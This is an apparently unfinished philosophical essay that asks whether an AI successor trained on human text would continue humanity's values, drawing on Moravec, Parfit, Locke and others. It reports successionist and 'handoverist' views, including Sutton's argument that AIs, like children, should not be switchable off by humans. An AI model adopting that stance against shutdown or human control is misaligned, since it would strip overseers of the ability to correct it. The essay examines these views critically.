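# What must carry over for an AI successor to count as continuing human values

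## The claim that an AI with human memories continues humanity

Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity as the leading form of intelligence would be good, or at least acceptable. The successor is the AI system or population of systems that takes humanity's place, whether or not any humans survive. Roboticists and futurists have argued for versions of the view since the 1980s. It reached a wider public in May 2026, when the journalist Sigal Samuel described its supporters in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*. They see AI as "our rightful heir", in Samuel's phrase, and think it wrong to hold it back even if humanity goes extinct.

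Some people who favor an AI successor also argue that humanity would not really be lost, because AI learns from the record that humans have left. A researcher at an AI company told Vox that the human spirit would live on through the text that AI models train on. This differs from claiming that the successor would be better than its makers, because humanity would still be lost if the successor were wiser and happier but had nothing human in it.

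Whether this claim offers any real consolation depends on what has to carry over. Memory carryover means that stored information or learned responses from an earlier being or population survive in a later one. Values are the things an agent cares about for their own sake, and they show in its choices, its reasons and any feelings it has. An AI could presumably inherit much of humanity's memory but few of its values.

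### Who says what passes to the successor

Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its best-known form in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In passages quoted on organism.earth, he foresees a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny" and a culture that passes from one generation of machines to the next without needing human bodies.

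Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, starts from the observation that humans have two heredities. DNA carries one, and the other, culture, passes from mind to mind through example, language, books and, lately, machines. He claims that culture is already by far the larger part of a human being, measured by information, and that it can exist on its own once there are fully intelligent robots. Such machines, "learning our skills, sharing our goals, and being shaped by our values", would be the children of human minds.

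That sentence lists goals and values beside skills, but Moravec gives no argument that they are passed on in the same way. Earlier in the same essay, he predicts that robots will slowly develop "purposes of their own" as they make more decisions alone. For the far future, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994) describes a separate mechanism for values. Moravec imagines beings that constantly redesign themselves but rarely alter a "constitution" of general principles, which serves as their moral code. He thinks the former humans among them would probably stay decent, partly because a good reputation is useful among immortals. But constitutions do occasionally change, by accident or after long study, and selection favours some changes over others. The built-in laws of companies that lose touch with human customers and voters would matter less and less.

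So Moravec, who supplied the phrase "mind children", expected human culture to have a future but made no firm promise about human values. His older essay *Harvard Doesn't Publish Science Fiction* (1988) is blunter. The economist Robin Hanson copied a long passage of it to a mailing list in *Re: Moravec article available* (2000). Moravec argues there that long-run survival requires change in directions nobody chooses, and that competition gradually erodes every inheritance. He concludes that it makes no ultimate difference whether machines carry the human heritage alone or together with copies of people, since the results will be "shaped by the universe and not by ourselves". This should alarm anyone who hopes that human values will last.

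Hanson is more definite about values. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he argues that AIs are humanity's descendants because their makers are endowing them with cultural "genes" such as love, laughter, law and liberty. He does not say that values arrive by themselves along with the memories.

Other successionists do not appeal to inheritance. Dan Faggella bases his case for a "worthy successor" (a phrase Moravec had used in 1991) on what he calls "potentia". Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, tentatively interprets this as the spark of life, and reports Faggella as holding that humans are morally bound to create a superior species and then make way for it. On that view, the successor is worthy because of what it is and what it can become, and it need not remember anybody or care about what humans care about.

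Richard Sutton, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the University of Alberta, compares AIs to children and says no parent would want to be able to switch off a child for doing the wrong thing. He made the comparison to David A. Price, whose Wall Street Journal essay named Sutton's camp the "cheerful apocalyptics", as Landymore reports in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton began by denying that there is "anything sacred about human DNA", according to the extract in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Sutton's case doesn't depend on children remembering their parents' lives or keeping their parents' values.

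Elon Musk used a starker image in October 2026, when he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for "a biological bootloader". The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of all these views, quotes the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's operating system and then has no further role. In this comparison, humanity helps bring about its successor but passes nothing of itself on to it.

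Refuting the argument from memory would take away the consolation it offers the researcher in Vox, but it would not weaken Faggella's or Sutton's position. Answering them requires an argument about what makes a future good.

"Handoverism" is closely related to successionism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI that would then direct the future of the species. Someone who favors this is a successionist in the sense used here, but may expect humans to go on living. In that case, humanity continues in the ordinary way, and its continuation does not depend on the AI's training text. Others expect the handover without favoring it. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo recounts a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who did not prefer permanent rule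 by AI, but thought it unavoidable and better than everybody dying. It would be unfair to count him as a supporter, since he was only resigned to the outcome.

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers a debunking account of why people come to hold such views. It suggests that people close to AI development feel a strain between their work and its dangers, and that cultural evolution selects for stories that relieve the strain by making them heroes of a good future. This may well be true of some people, but it doesn't affect whether the argument from memory is sound.

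### Where the caterpillar comes in

Comparisons with metamorphosis predate the current debate. In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) used the word for uploading, the transfer of a human mind into a computer. In his story, a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that simulates it. The patient presses a button to try the simulation in place of the tissue, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then removes the tissue and repeats the process with the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind is running on a machine. Moravec tells the patient, "Your metamorphosis is complete." The procedure copies the patient's own brain, including its memories.

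The podcaster Joe Rogan's version is looser, because it makes no claim about memory and leaves open what happens to human values. In a 2024 conversation with Tucker Carlson, which Biles (2024) describes in *Joe Rogan Spins Bizarre Take on Evolution and AI*, Rogan suggested that AI could become "God". Rude Vulture's *Joe Rogan thinks the only thing stopping AI from being a God* and Calfkicker's *Joe Rogan* both report that he called humanity an "electronic caterpillar" and added, "We're making this little cocoon." He meant that people drive technology forward by buying newer phones and faster cars, but nobody can picture what will come out at the end. He returned to the image in July 2025 in an episode with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. According to Shortform's summary of *#2345*, the two also discussed whether a superintelligent AI would value empathy, creativity and spirituality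 or find them redundant.

The caterpillar comparison is also slightly odd. A caterpillar goes into its own cocoon, and the butterfly develops from its body, whereas humans stay outside the machines they build and put their writing in.

The idea that memory survives transformation comes from biology. Experimenters have found that moths can avoid an odour they learned to fear as caterpillars, and Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, uses metamorphosis to think about how memories outlast the brains that first held them. In *Why We Fear Diverse Intelligence Like AI*, Levin claims that living things and AI belong in one space of possible minds, and he asks why evolution should have a monopoly on producing beings with preferences and goals. He also says that all learning replaces a past self with a new version, but he does not say that AI would continue humanity as a butterfly continues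 a caterpillar.

Levin describes his argument as about "beings who are not like us" rather than about AI, and he calls present AIs "meager". He thinks it is too early to say where any given AI belongs among possible minds, because nobody has a good definition of true intelligence or an inner perspective. He is asking how people should recognise and treat unfamiliar minds, and a mind could deserve compassion without having inherited anything from the people who show it.

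### The argument in four steps

None of these writers sets out the argument from memory in full. Put together from its parts, it goes like this:

1. AI retains humanity's memories.
2. Whatever retains a thing's memories through radical change continues that thing.
3. So AI continues humanity.
4. Whatever continues humanity continues its values.

If all these steps are right, human values live on in AI. The argument is valid if "memories" means the same thing in steps 1 and 2, and "continues" means the same thing in steps 2, 3 and 4. Either word could change meaning between steps, and both cause problems for the argument.

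The word "memories" can refer to three different things. A woman who recalls her wedding day has an episodic memory, a memory of an event she lived through. Her grandson, who knows the date and the name of the church, has factual knowledge. If she flinches at the sound of brakes because of an old car crash, she has a learned trait, a lasting change in behaviour that experience produced, and she could keep the flinch after forgetting the crash. The moths show a learned trait, which they could have without remembering being caterpillars.

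An AI model trained on a million memoirs is mostly in the grandson's position. It can supply the date and the church, and it may reproduce human habits of response, which is something like having learned traits at second hand, but it did not attend the wedding. So step 1 is most secure when "memories" means factual knowledge. Step 2, however, is appealing mostly because of episodic memory. People who imagine surviving some drastic change with their memories intact imagine recalling their own childhoods, and many of them would not see access to a good file on those childhoods as the same thing. Encyclopedias contain a great deal about the Roman Empire without continuing it. Moravec himself remarks that humanity's biological heritage will be safe in libraries, and he doesn't suggest that the biological species lives on there.

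A defender can reply that an AI, unlike an encyclopedia, reasons with what it has learned, acts on it and adds to it. That difference is real, but it means continuing humanity depends less on keeping the memories than on how the successor uses them, and that use depends on what it cares about.

Moravec's own speculation raises another problem for step 2. In *After Life*, uploaded minds swap and merge their memories until each remembers mostly other people's experiences and its own memories are spread among other minds. If retaining someone's memories were enough to continue that person, each mind would continue thousands of people, each of whom would also continue in thousands of other minds. Moravec accepts this and concludes that identity will lose its present meaning. But that conclusion undermines the consolation, because "humanity continues" is consoling only if it means something worth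 taking comfort in.

Different kinds of evidence bear on these two steps. Experiments on AI models can show what they retain from human text. Philosophers' arguments about personal identity bear on whether retaining memories is enough for a person to continue, and extending the result from one person to a whole species and its culture takes a further argument. Work on animals whose nervous systems are rebuilt can show that learning sometimes survives, but not that its survival makes the later animal a continuation of the earlier one. Surveys of what people count as the same person are good evidence about that concept, but weaker evidence about whether applying it to machines makes sense.

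### Why the step from continuation to values is the hard one

Even if AI did continue humanity in some sense, the claim in step 4 that humanity's values carry over too depends on what "continues" means. If continuing humanity requires keeping its values, step 4 is true by definition, but step 2 becomes the claim that whatever retains the memories also keeps the values, which is the point in dispute. If continuing humanity only means retaining its memories, then step 2 is true by definition and step 4 is a factual claim that might be false.

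An AI with human memories might not continue humanity, because it could know what people value without being moved by those values itself. A competent swindler knows exactly what the victim cares about but doesn't share the concern. In Moravec's *After Life*, a robot has a simulator that models the mental states of the people around it. A separate module sends a "trouble" signal whenever the simulator shows that someone is in distress, and these signals gradually train the robot to act kindly. Without that module, the simulator would presumably predict distress just as well, but nothing in the robot would push it towards kindness.

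The example shows that it is logically possible to know human values fully and have none of them. It proves nothing about today's language models, which don't have this design. These models learn to predict text in pretraining, and post-training then shapes how they behave. Experiments are needed to find out which stage, if either, gives a model values.

Moravec's uploaded patient, by contrast, keeps nearly all of his memories, but his motives begin to change. Moravec says that one of the first things the patient will want to do is delay the onset of boredom, so that he can work happily on very long problems. In the 1991 version, the patient's friends soon complain that he has become more like the machines than the human he once was. It is less clear whether this is a loss. Value preservation, as the term is used here, means that the later being holds the earlier one's values, or values reached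 from them by changes the earlier one could accept. The patient chose this change, and if it is acceptable, that is because he chose it. His memories don't make it acceptable, because they would be just as complete if someone else had made the change.

Real cases of brain injury and dementia also provide evidence on this point. If some patients lose their memories but keep caring about the same things, while others remember everything but stop caring, then a person can lose either memory or values and keep the other. Psychologists call this a double dissociation, and it would be hard to reconcile with the idea that values carry over whenever memories do.

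Some successionists would not want step 4 to be true. Vox describes some who oppose aligning AI with human values because they expect AIs to become morally superior to humans. They can hardly offer the survival of human values as a comfort, unless they mean that the successor will keep the good ones.

### Uploads, models trained on text, and systems designed afresh

Whether the argument works also depends on how the successor is made. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, separates people who want posthumans to be transformed humans, by uploading or merging with machines, from people who would build autonomous AIs from scratch to displace humanity. Torres thinks both approaches lead to human extinction and objects that the word "successionism" draws attention away from the first group. The distinction is useful here whether or not that objection is right. An upload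 would have one person's episodic memories, so step 1 is easy to grant for that person, and a civilisation of uploads would have the memories of many people. A system designed from scratch, with no human material in it, has no human memories of any kind, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

A model trained on human text, the case the researcher in Vox had in mind, falls between a scanned human brain and a system designed from scratch. If such a system later read every book in the world, it would know humans as a historian knows the Romans, from outside and with its own concerns already in place. A language model learns from human text much earlier, while training is still forming whatever concerns it will have. This seems to be the best reason to think that the model might inherit more than information.

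## What philosophers say must persist for a person to continue

Step 2 of the argument from memory is the claim that whatever retains a thing's memories through radical change continues that thing. Philosophers have debated this claim as it applies to individual people since the 1690s. Hardly anyone now defends the version in which memory alone makes someone the same person, and the reasons for rejecting it are relevant to what an AI could inherit from human text.

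### Locke's criterion and two old objections

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, John Locke distinguishes a man from a person. A man is an animal, and he stays the same man as long as one life continues in one organised body, even as its matter changes. A person is a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. Locke argues that consciousness makes someone the same person, and that a person extends back as far as that consciousness reaches to past actions and thoughts. If a severed little finger took a man's consciousness with it, Locke says, the finger would be the person, and the rest of the body would no longer be part of that person.

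Locke accepts the odd result that if Socrates awake was never conscious of what Socrates asleep had thought, they are different persons, and punishing one for the other's thoughts would be like punishing a man for what his twin did. Most readers have taken consciousness of the past to mean episodic memory. On that reading, nobody could forget anything they had done, because an action they couldn't remember would have been done by someone else.

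The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid used a story, reprinted in Futility Closet's *Mistaken Identity* (2008), to show that Locke's memory criterion leads to a contradiction. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captures an enemy standard and still remembers the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. By Locke's criterion, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the general doesn't remember being the boy, so by the same criterion he isn't.

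Reid rejected the criterion rather than trying to repair it. He thought memory is evidence of identity but doesn't create it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* explains. Someone who remembers being at her graduation knows she was there, but remembering it doesn't make her the person who graduated.

Bishop Joseph Butler had made a different objection in 1736, in a dissertation that Project Canterbury hosts online. He argued that someone must already be the same person in order to be conscious of it, so that consciousness can't be what makes them the same person. Suppose a man sincerely seems to remember fighting at Waterloo. This is a real memory, rather than a delusion, only if he was the soldier who fought there. Identifying real memories therefore requires already knowing whether the two are the same person, so a definition of identity that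 relies on real memories is circular.

### Remembering what somebody else lived through

Reid's problem was fairly easy to fix. The general remembers being the officer, and the officer remembered being the boy, so a chain of overlapping memories joins the general to the boy even though no single memory does. To solve Butler's problem, Sydney Shoemaker (1970) introduced the concept of quasi-memory in *Persons and Their Pasts*. Quasi-remembering an event is just like remembering it, except that somebody must have been aware of the event at the time, but not necessarily the person who now quasi-remembers it. Ordinary remembering is the special case in which the two are the same person. As Roache (2006) explains in *A defence of quasi-memory*, I can infer from a quasi-memory of doing something that somebody did it, but not, from that alone, that it was me. A definition of personal identity can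 therefore use quasi-memory without being circular.

Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, illustrates the idea with a woman named Jane. Surgeons copy some of a man named Paul's memory traces into her brain, and she wakes up seeming to remember Venice, where she has never been. She recalls forked lightning striking both a bell tower and the funnel of a passing tugboat. Paul confirms that he saw it and has kept the newspaper report. Parfit thinks Jane should conclude that she knows how the lightning looked to Paul. But she is not Paul, and in one of her new memories she sees Paul's face in the mirror while shaving "her" beard.

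Shoemaker argues that quasi-memory is of little use if it only has to match what someone once saw. Suppose someone quasi-remembers a stone rolling from the top of a hill to the middle, and then from the middle to the bottom. If matching is enough, two people on different hills may have seen two different stones, and perhaps no stone ever rolled all the way down. Shoemaker therefore also requires the quasi-memory to come from the original experience through the kind of causal chain that produces ordinary memories. If such a chain connects two mental states and has never branched, he says, they belong to the same person.

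The philosopher Marya Schechtman doubts that memories can move like this. She argues that a memory gets part of its content from its place in a whole psychology, so some of that content would be lost in a very different mind. *Further thoughts on memory*, a reply to her and two other critics, answers that content depends on a person's relations to the physical and social world, and that cases of amnesia cast doubt on her view. John McDowell renews Butler's objection, arguing that the newer accounts are also circular, and *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) disputes his argument. If Schechtman is right, the problem is worse for an AI than for Jane, who has a human body and a human past of her own to fit Paul's memories into.

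### Whether a model trained on diaries remembers anything

If the woman who recalls her wedding day had kept a diary for sixty years, a company could train a model on it that describes the wedding in the first person. The model might have quasi-memories of her life, or it might only reproduce what the diary records.

Shoemaker rules out knowledge that somebody infers from present records, such as diaries. An archive with a search tool fails that test. The model is a harder case because it doesn't need to look anything up. Training has changed the numbers that determine what it writes, so it could still describe the wedding if every copy of the diary were destroyed. In that respect, it has something like a memory trace.

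But the trace came about in the wrong way. Shoemaker borrows a case in which a man tells a friend about an event, forgets it completely, and later hears about it from the friend. His own experience is a cause of what he now knows, but he doesn't remember the event. In a similar case from Parfit, a climber's companion shouts something just before the climber falls and is knocked unconscious. The companion later tells the climber what he shouted, and years afterwards the climber seems to remember hearing it. He did hear it, but his apparent memory comes from what his companion told him. In both cases the causal chain runs through somebody's description, as it does between the wedding and the model.

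Shoemaker doesn't try to say in general which causal chains are of the right kind. His cases and Parfit's suggest that the experience must leave a trace in the person who has it, and that the later state must come from that trace, or a copy of it, without anyone having to put the experience into words. One sign of such a link would be accurate detail that nobody wrote down, as when Jane knew about the lightning before Paul told her. The model has information about how the church smelled only if the diary mentions it. Otherwise, its description would be a guess based on other people's accounts of churches. Moravec's imagined brain scan would presumably supply the right link, since it copies the brain rather than its owner's writing.

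A defender of the model could appeal to a looser version of Parfit's theory, which allows any cause, so the route through the diary wouldn't matter. But it would still have to seem to the model that it remembers the wedding. Writing a convincing first-person account doesn't settle whether it seems that way to the model, since novelists write such accounts for people who never existed.

The number of contributors also matters. Shoemaker imagines that blood carries memories, so that someone who has a transfusion quasi-remembers a few of the donor's actions. He compares the donor's contribution to a small tributary joining a river. The patient remains the same person because his own past is the main stream, and no tributary is larger. A real language model learns from millions of writers and had no life of its own before training. Even if everything it learned were quasi-memory, it would have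 no main stream, and no one writer would have a good claim to continue in it.

Text may carry values better than it carries episodic memories. A daughter who reads her dead father's letters about music can come to love music as genuinely as he did, but she can't come to remember his first concert. So a value can be real even if it was acquired through words, which would disqualify a memory. Still, the father doesn't live on in his daughter just because they both love music.

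### Parfit's definitions

Parfit agrees with Locke that psychology matters, but he counts much more than memory. He starts with direct connections between a mind at two times. A memory connects a person to an earlier experience, and an act connects her to the earlier intention that she is carrying out. A belief, a desire or a trait of character makes a connection simply by lasting. From these, Parfit defines two relations:

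- Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct psychological connections. It comes in degrees, from a single connection to many thousands.
- Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of *strong* connectedness.

Connectedness is strong when there are enough direct connections. Parfit thinks no one can plausibly say exactly how many are enough, but he claims that the number over any day is enough if it is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person.

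Parfit needs both relations because identity is transitive and strong connectedness isn't. If the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, then the general is the boy. Parfit is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and yesterday he was strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on, but he remembers little of any day twenty years ago. Continuity still holds over such gaps. On what he calls the Psychological Criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it hasn't branched to produce two later people.

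Three versions of the criterion differ over what must cause the continuity. The narrow version requires the normal cause, which for memory includes the survival of the brain. The wide version accepts any reliable cause, and the widest accepts any cause. Under the narrow version, someone's character can change radically and still be continuous if the change is deliberate, or comes from ageing or a natural response to experience. It is not continuous if somebody produces a radical and unwanted change by tampering with the brain.

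Parfit thinks the choice between the versions matters less than it seems, because what matters is psychological connectedness or continuity, whatever its cause, rather than identity. In his view, having a machine destroy his body and build an exact replica on Mars would be about as good as ordinary survival, whether or not anyone considered the replica to be him.

Parfit also holds that a person could survive complete amnesia, because the other connections, such as desires and character, are important enough to preserve identity on their own. This weakens the argument from memory, since a successor that has only the memories would lack much of what he counts toward a person's survival.

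### Counting the links

Parfit's list includes desires and character as well as memories, but the total number of surviving items can stay high even when the smallest category is lost. Suppose a mind has 90 memories and 10 values, and each counts as one link to its original state. It then goes through ten changes, each of which preserves 99% of its remaining memories and 80% of its remaining values. After *n* changes, 90 × 0.99ⁿ + 10 × 0.8ⁿ of the original links remain.

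| Steps | Memories left | Values left | Links left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 1 | 89.1 | 8.0 | 97.1 |
| 5 | 85.6 | 3.3 | 88.9 |
| 10 | 81.4 | 1.1 | 82.5 |

About 82 of the 100 links remain at the end, but only about one of the ten values does. Anyone who required only half of the total links to remain would conclude that the mind had easily survived. The number of values falls below half at the fourth step, but the total number of links wouldn't until the 59th, if the process went on that long.

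The figures assume that each surviving memory or value runs the same risk at every step, regardless of what happened earlier or what happens to the others. The fractions are therefore averages, and the chance that no value survives ten steps is roughly one in three. Real losses may not be independent in this way. If every step threatened the same two values and the same few memories, eight values would last to the end and the total would be about 97. If each step removed a different two of the original values, none would be left after five steps, but the total after ten would still be about 81. The total therefore differs little between a mind that has kept most of its values and one that has lost them all.

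A large number of memories can hide a loss of values when the two are counted together. Counting the values separately helps, but only if the comparison is between the beginning and the end. The mind keeps 80% of its values at each step, which is well over half, so if each stage is compared only with the one before, the chain counts as continuous even under a rule that applies the threshold to values alone.

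Parfit says in a note that there are many ways to count connections, and that some kinds should count for more than others, with the distinctive ones counting most. For example, remembering how to speak English does little to make someone the person they are, because all English speakers remember it. But for the ten-step total to fall below half, each value would have to count for a little more than nine memories. No choice of weights would break the chain, because every step keeps at least 80% of everything.

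Parfit's rule of giving extra weight to what is distinctive suits the question of whether a particular woman survives, because her devotion to an obscure composer distinguishes her more than her dislike of pain does. The rule is awkward when applied to humanity's values, because someone who hopes they will last probably cares most about the ones nearly everyone shares, and the rule would give those less weight.

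The numbers are invented, and it's not obvious that a value should count as one link. A mother's love for her son shows in thousands of intentions over the years, and counting each one would give a very different total. This is a reason to distrust any single score.

### The Russian who asked to be thought dead

Parfit's best-known example is about a man who loses his ideals but keeps nearly everything else. A young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. In Parfit's 1984 version, the Russian also tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having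 ceased to exist and regard the later man as only his "corrupted later self".

In middle age he does ask, and says he releases her from the promise. Normally a person of sound mind can waive a promise made to him, and nothing is clouding the husband's judgement, unlike that of an addict begging for cigarettes or Odysseus tied to the mast. Parfit says the wife can still think herself bound, because she made her promise to the young man she loved, and he is no longer there to release her. Parfit finds this way of thinking understandable and natural. He says only that the loss of the young man's ideals is *in certain ways* like a death, not that the young man is literally dead.

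*Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) contains an earlier telling in which the Russian calls the man he may become his "later self", without the word "corrupted". The change matters a little because the 1984 wording makes it sound as though the wife's loyalty depends on the new views being worse, when the argument only requires that the old ones be essential to him.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that the husband has lost his socialism but not all his memories, traits and projects. The wife made her promise to the whole man and "not only to the socialist aspect of him", so if some of that man remains, he keeps some right to release her. Beck also notes that the wife has changed in twenty years, so perhaps she is no longer the woman who promised. And if a change of self counts as a death, he argues, the marriage vow has lapsed and she is a widow with no power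 to revoke the document.

Parfit has a fairly good answer to the absurdities about widowhood, since he never claimed that a change of ideals is like death for every purpose. Beck's first point is stronger, because by any ordinary count of links the middle-aged landowner is the young socialist. But the young man was asking a different question. He knew that somebody would have his memories, and he told his wife that this was no comfort to him. It would be hard to persuade him otherwise by pointing out how many links were left.

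Parfit also gives character more weight than memory in judging whether someone deserves punishment. He rejects Locke's view that people deserve no punishment for crimes they have forgotten. His example is a ninety-year-old man, a worthy winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Although the man remembers the crime clearly, Parfit thinks he may no longer deserve to be punished for it.

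### Williams on a future worth wanting

The philosopher Bernard Williams distinguishes surviving from wanting to survive in "The Makropulos Case" (1973). He takes his title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, who drank an elixir of life and has stayed 42 for three hundred years. Now bored and indifferent to everything, she refuses to drink the elixir again and dies.

Williams sets two conditions that an endless life must meet for him to want it. He must clearly be the one living it, and it must be suitably related to the aims he now has in wanting to survive at all. The second condition rests on what he calls categorical desires. Most desires are conditional on being alive, as when a man wants dinner tonight if he will be here then. A categorical desire, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, gives him a reason to stay alive.

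Williams thinks immortality can't meet both conditions for long. If Elina's character stays the same, she eventually exhausts everything that could interest someone like her. If it changes enough to keep her interested, it's unclear why she should now look forward to a life built on concerns she doesn't have. John Martin Fischer replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994) that some pleasures can be repeated indefinitely without going stale, and that a person could reasonably welcome a future character that grew out of the present one by the right sort of steps. Fischer's reply seems right about many lives, since most twenty-year-olds would accept becoming a sixty-year-old with different interests. But Williams's second condition still applies, because whether the steps are acceptable depends on how they relate to what the person cares about.

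A theory that memory is enough for survival would help with only the first condition. Even if a successor that remembered Elina's life were Elina, its aims might have nothing to do with hers.

### Making cares or a life story central

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt goes further than Williams and treats what a person cares about as part of who he is. In "Autonomy, Necessity, and Love" (1994), he argues that some cares limit what a person can bring himself to do. A mother who can't bring herself to abandon her child is physically able to walk away but can't will herself to, and she wouldn't wish it otherwise. For Frankfurt, these limits define the shape of a person's will. He uses Agamemnon to show what happens when they collapse. Agamemnon loves both his daughter and his army and must choose between them. Whichever he betrays, he also betrays himself, and Frankfurt writes that there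 is a sense in which the man he had been no longer exists.

But people do outlive their deepest cares. Agamemnon sails to Troy after killing his daughter, and his wife murders him when he comes home. If he had ceased to exist when he killed his daughter, his wife would have murdered someone else. Frankfurt's defender can reply that the qualifier "a sense in which" matters. The same human being goes on living and is still responsible for what he did, but the will that made him this particular agent has broken. That reply works, and it addresses what the Russian feared, but it leaves open Locke's question of when an earlier and a later person are the same.

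Schechtman, who doubted that memories could survive a transplant, makes that distinction explicit in *The Constitution of Selves* (1996). One question is whether people at two different times are the same person, and the other is which actions, experiences and traits truly belong to a person. She thinks philosophers have concentrated on the first, although the second explains most of what people care about in survival. She answers the second by arguing that a person makes a life her own by understanding it as a continuing story, in which her past makes sense of what she does now. The person must be able to explain parts of the story when asked, and it must fit the facts, so a man who tells his life as Napoleon's doesn't become Napoleon.

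The second constraint is an obstacle for the model that learned from the diary. If it tells the woman's story as its own, the account falsely places it at a wedding. It could tell a true story about being made from her diary, but that would be the story of a different life.

Galen Strawson attacked the narrative approach in "Against Narrativity" (2004). He says he has little sense of his life as a story, or of his future self as himself in the sense that matters to him, and that many people who live well are the same. Schechtman can reply that the story may be mostly implicit. Someone who pays into a pension and feels bound by last year's promise is treating his life as one life, even if he never narrates it. This seems a fair reply to Strawson, but it doesn't help with infants or people with severe dementia, who may not do even that. In *Staying Alive* (2014), Schechtman took a broader view,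 in which a person's life also includes her body and the way other people treat her, so her family can help sustain her identity when she can't do so herself.

### The view that people are animals

All these accounts make a person's survival depend on the mind. Parfit retells Bernard Williams's well-known argument against this view. A surgeon tells his prisoner that he will cause him pain and, while it lasts, flip some switches. The first will wipe out the prisoner's memories, the next will give him Napoleon's memories, and the last will give him Napoleon's character. None of this seems to give the prisoner a reason to stop dreading the pain. If he is right to dread it, he is also right to expect that he will be there to feel it, with none of his former memories or character.

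Parfit answers by imagining a long range of operations, each with a few more switches flipped than the last. At some point in the range, the resulting man would be wholly like Napoleon, but it is hard to believe that a single switch makes the difference between life and death. Parfit concludes that in some cases the question "Am I about to die?" has no answer, even for someone who knows all the facts. He may be right, but his conclusion does little to calm the prisoner, who still expects to feel pain.

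Eric Olson's *The Human Animal* (1997) defends animalism, the bodily view that each of us is a human animal and continues for as long as that animal's life does. In effect, Olson holds that Locke's account of the same *man* is the right account of us. On this view, psychological continuity is neither necessary nor sufficient for us to continue. A patient in a permanent vegetative state still exists, and each of us was once a foetus with no mental life. Olson's main argument is that a living human animal sits in your chair, has your brain, and presumably thinks. If you are something other than that animal, two thinkers are sitting there with the same thoughts, and you cannot tell which one you are.

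Most people who reject animalism do so because of transplants. If surgeons moved a woman's cerebrum, the part of the brain that supports thought and memory, into another body, nearly everyone would say that she went with it. Olson has to say that she stays behind as a living animal without a cerebrum. He replies that this reaction may be about something other than identity. The patient who wakes up with her memories and her love for her family has what matters about her, so it's natural to treat that patient as her, even if she is strictly the animal left behind. Olson can draw here on Parfit's view that identity isn't what matters. The reply is coherent, but it makes identity less interesting than people had supposed.

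If a person is an animal, as animalism holds, then a person can't continue in software, because an animal can't turn into a program. Animalism does allow a caterpillar to become a butterfly and remain the same animal. Parfit himself says that the egg, caterpillar, chrysalis and butterfly of a Camberwell Beauty are four stages of one organism, because the organism is physically continuous. He contrasts this with an artist who paints over a self-portrait to make a picture of his father. The two pictures look more alike than a caterpillar and a butterfly do, but the self-portrait no longer exists. By the standard of physical continuity, the butterfly would be the same insect even if it remembered nothing.

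## Whether humanity can continue in beings that are not human

A complete theory of what makes someone the same person would still not explain what makes humanity the same from one century to the next. Humanity has continued since 1800 even though everyone alive then has died. People could also conceivably outlast humanity. In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler (2024) describes a "benign" extinction in which all humans become posthuman, so humanity disappears but its members survive.

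Theories of personal identity also rule out forms of continuation that are ordinary for a species. On Parfit's criterion, a person who divides into two is not the same person as either of them, but a people can split into two colonies without coming to an end. Children don't remember their parents' lives, so the psychological connectedness Parfit describes barely holds between generations, yet humanity usually continues by having children. Birth, upbringing and shared institutions link the generations, and an AI successor might keep some of these links and lack others.

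### A city with new citizens

In the third book of the *Politics*, included in *The Complete Aristotle*, Aristotle asks a similar question about cities. A city might stay the same while its citizens die and are born, as a river does while its water flows away. But Aristotle doubts that having the same stock of people in the same place is enough to make it the same city. A city is a partnership of citizens in a constitution, so when the constitution changes, the city is a different one. In the same way, a tragic chorus differs from a comic one even if the same people sing in both. He concludes that a city's sameness lies chiefly in its constitution, whether its inhabitants are the same or entirely different.

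A successionist might welcome that conclusion, because if humanity is like a city, it could continue after AIs replaced every human, as long as the constitution stayed the same. But the city's records don't affect whether it remains the same city. On Aristotle's view, a general who overthrows a democracy rules a different city, even if he keeps its libraries and court archives intact.

Elsewhere in the *Politics*, Aristotle says that a constitution settles who governs and what goal the community pursues, which makes it more like a set of values than a store of memories. The comparison is hard to apply to humanity, which has never had one constitution or agreed on one goal. Many people would also reject his answer and say that Athens was still Athens under the Thirty Tyrants. Aristotle leaves open whether a city must honour its old agreements after a change of government.

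### Whether an AI could be one of "us"

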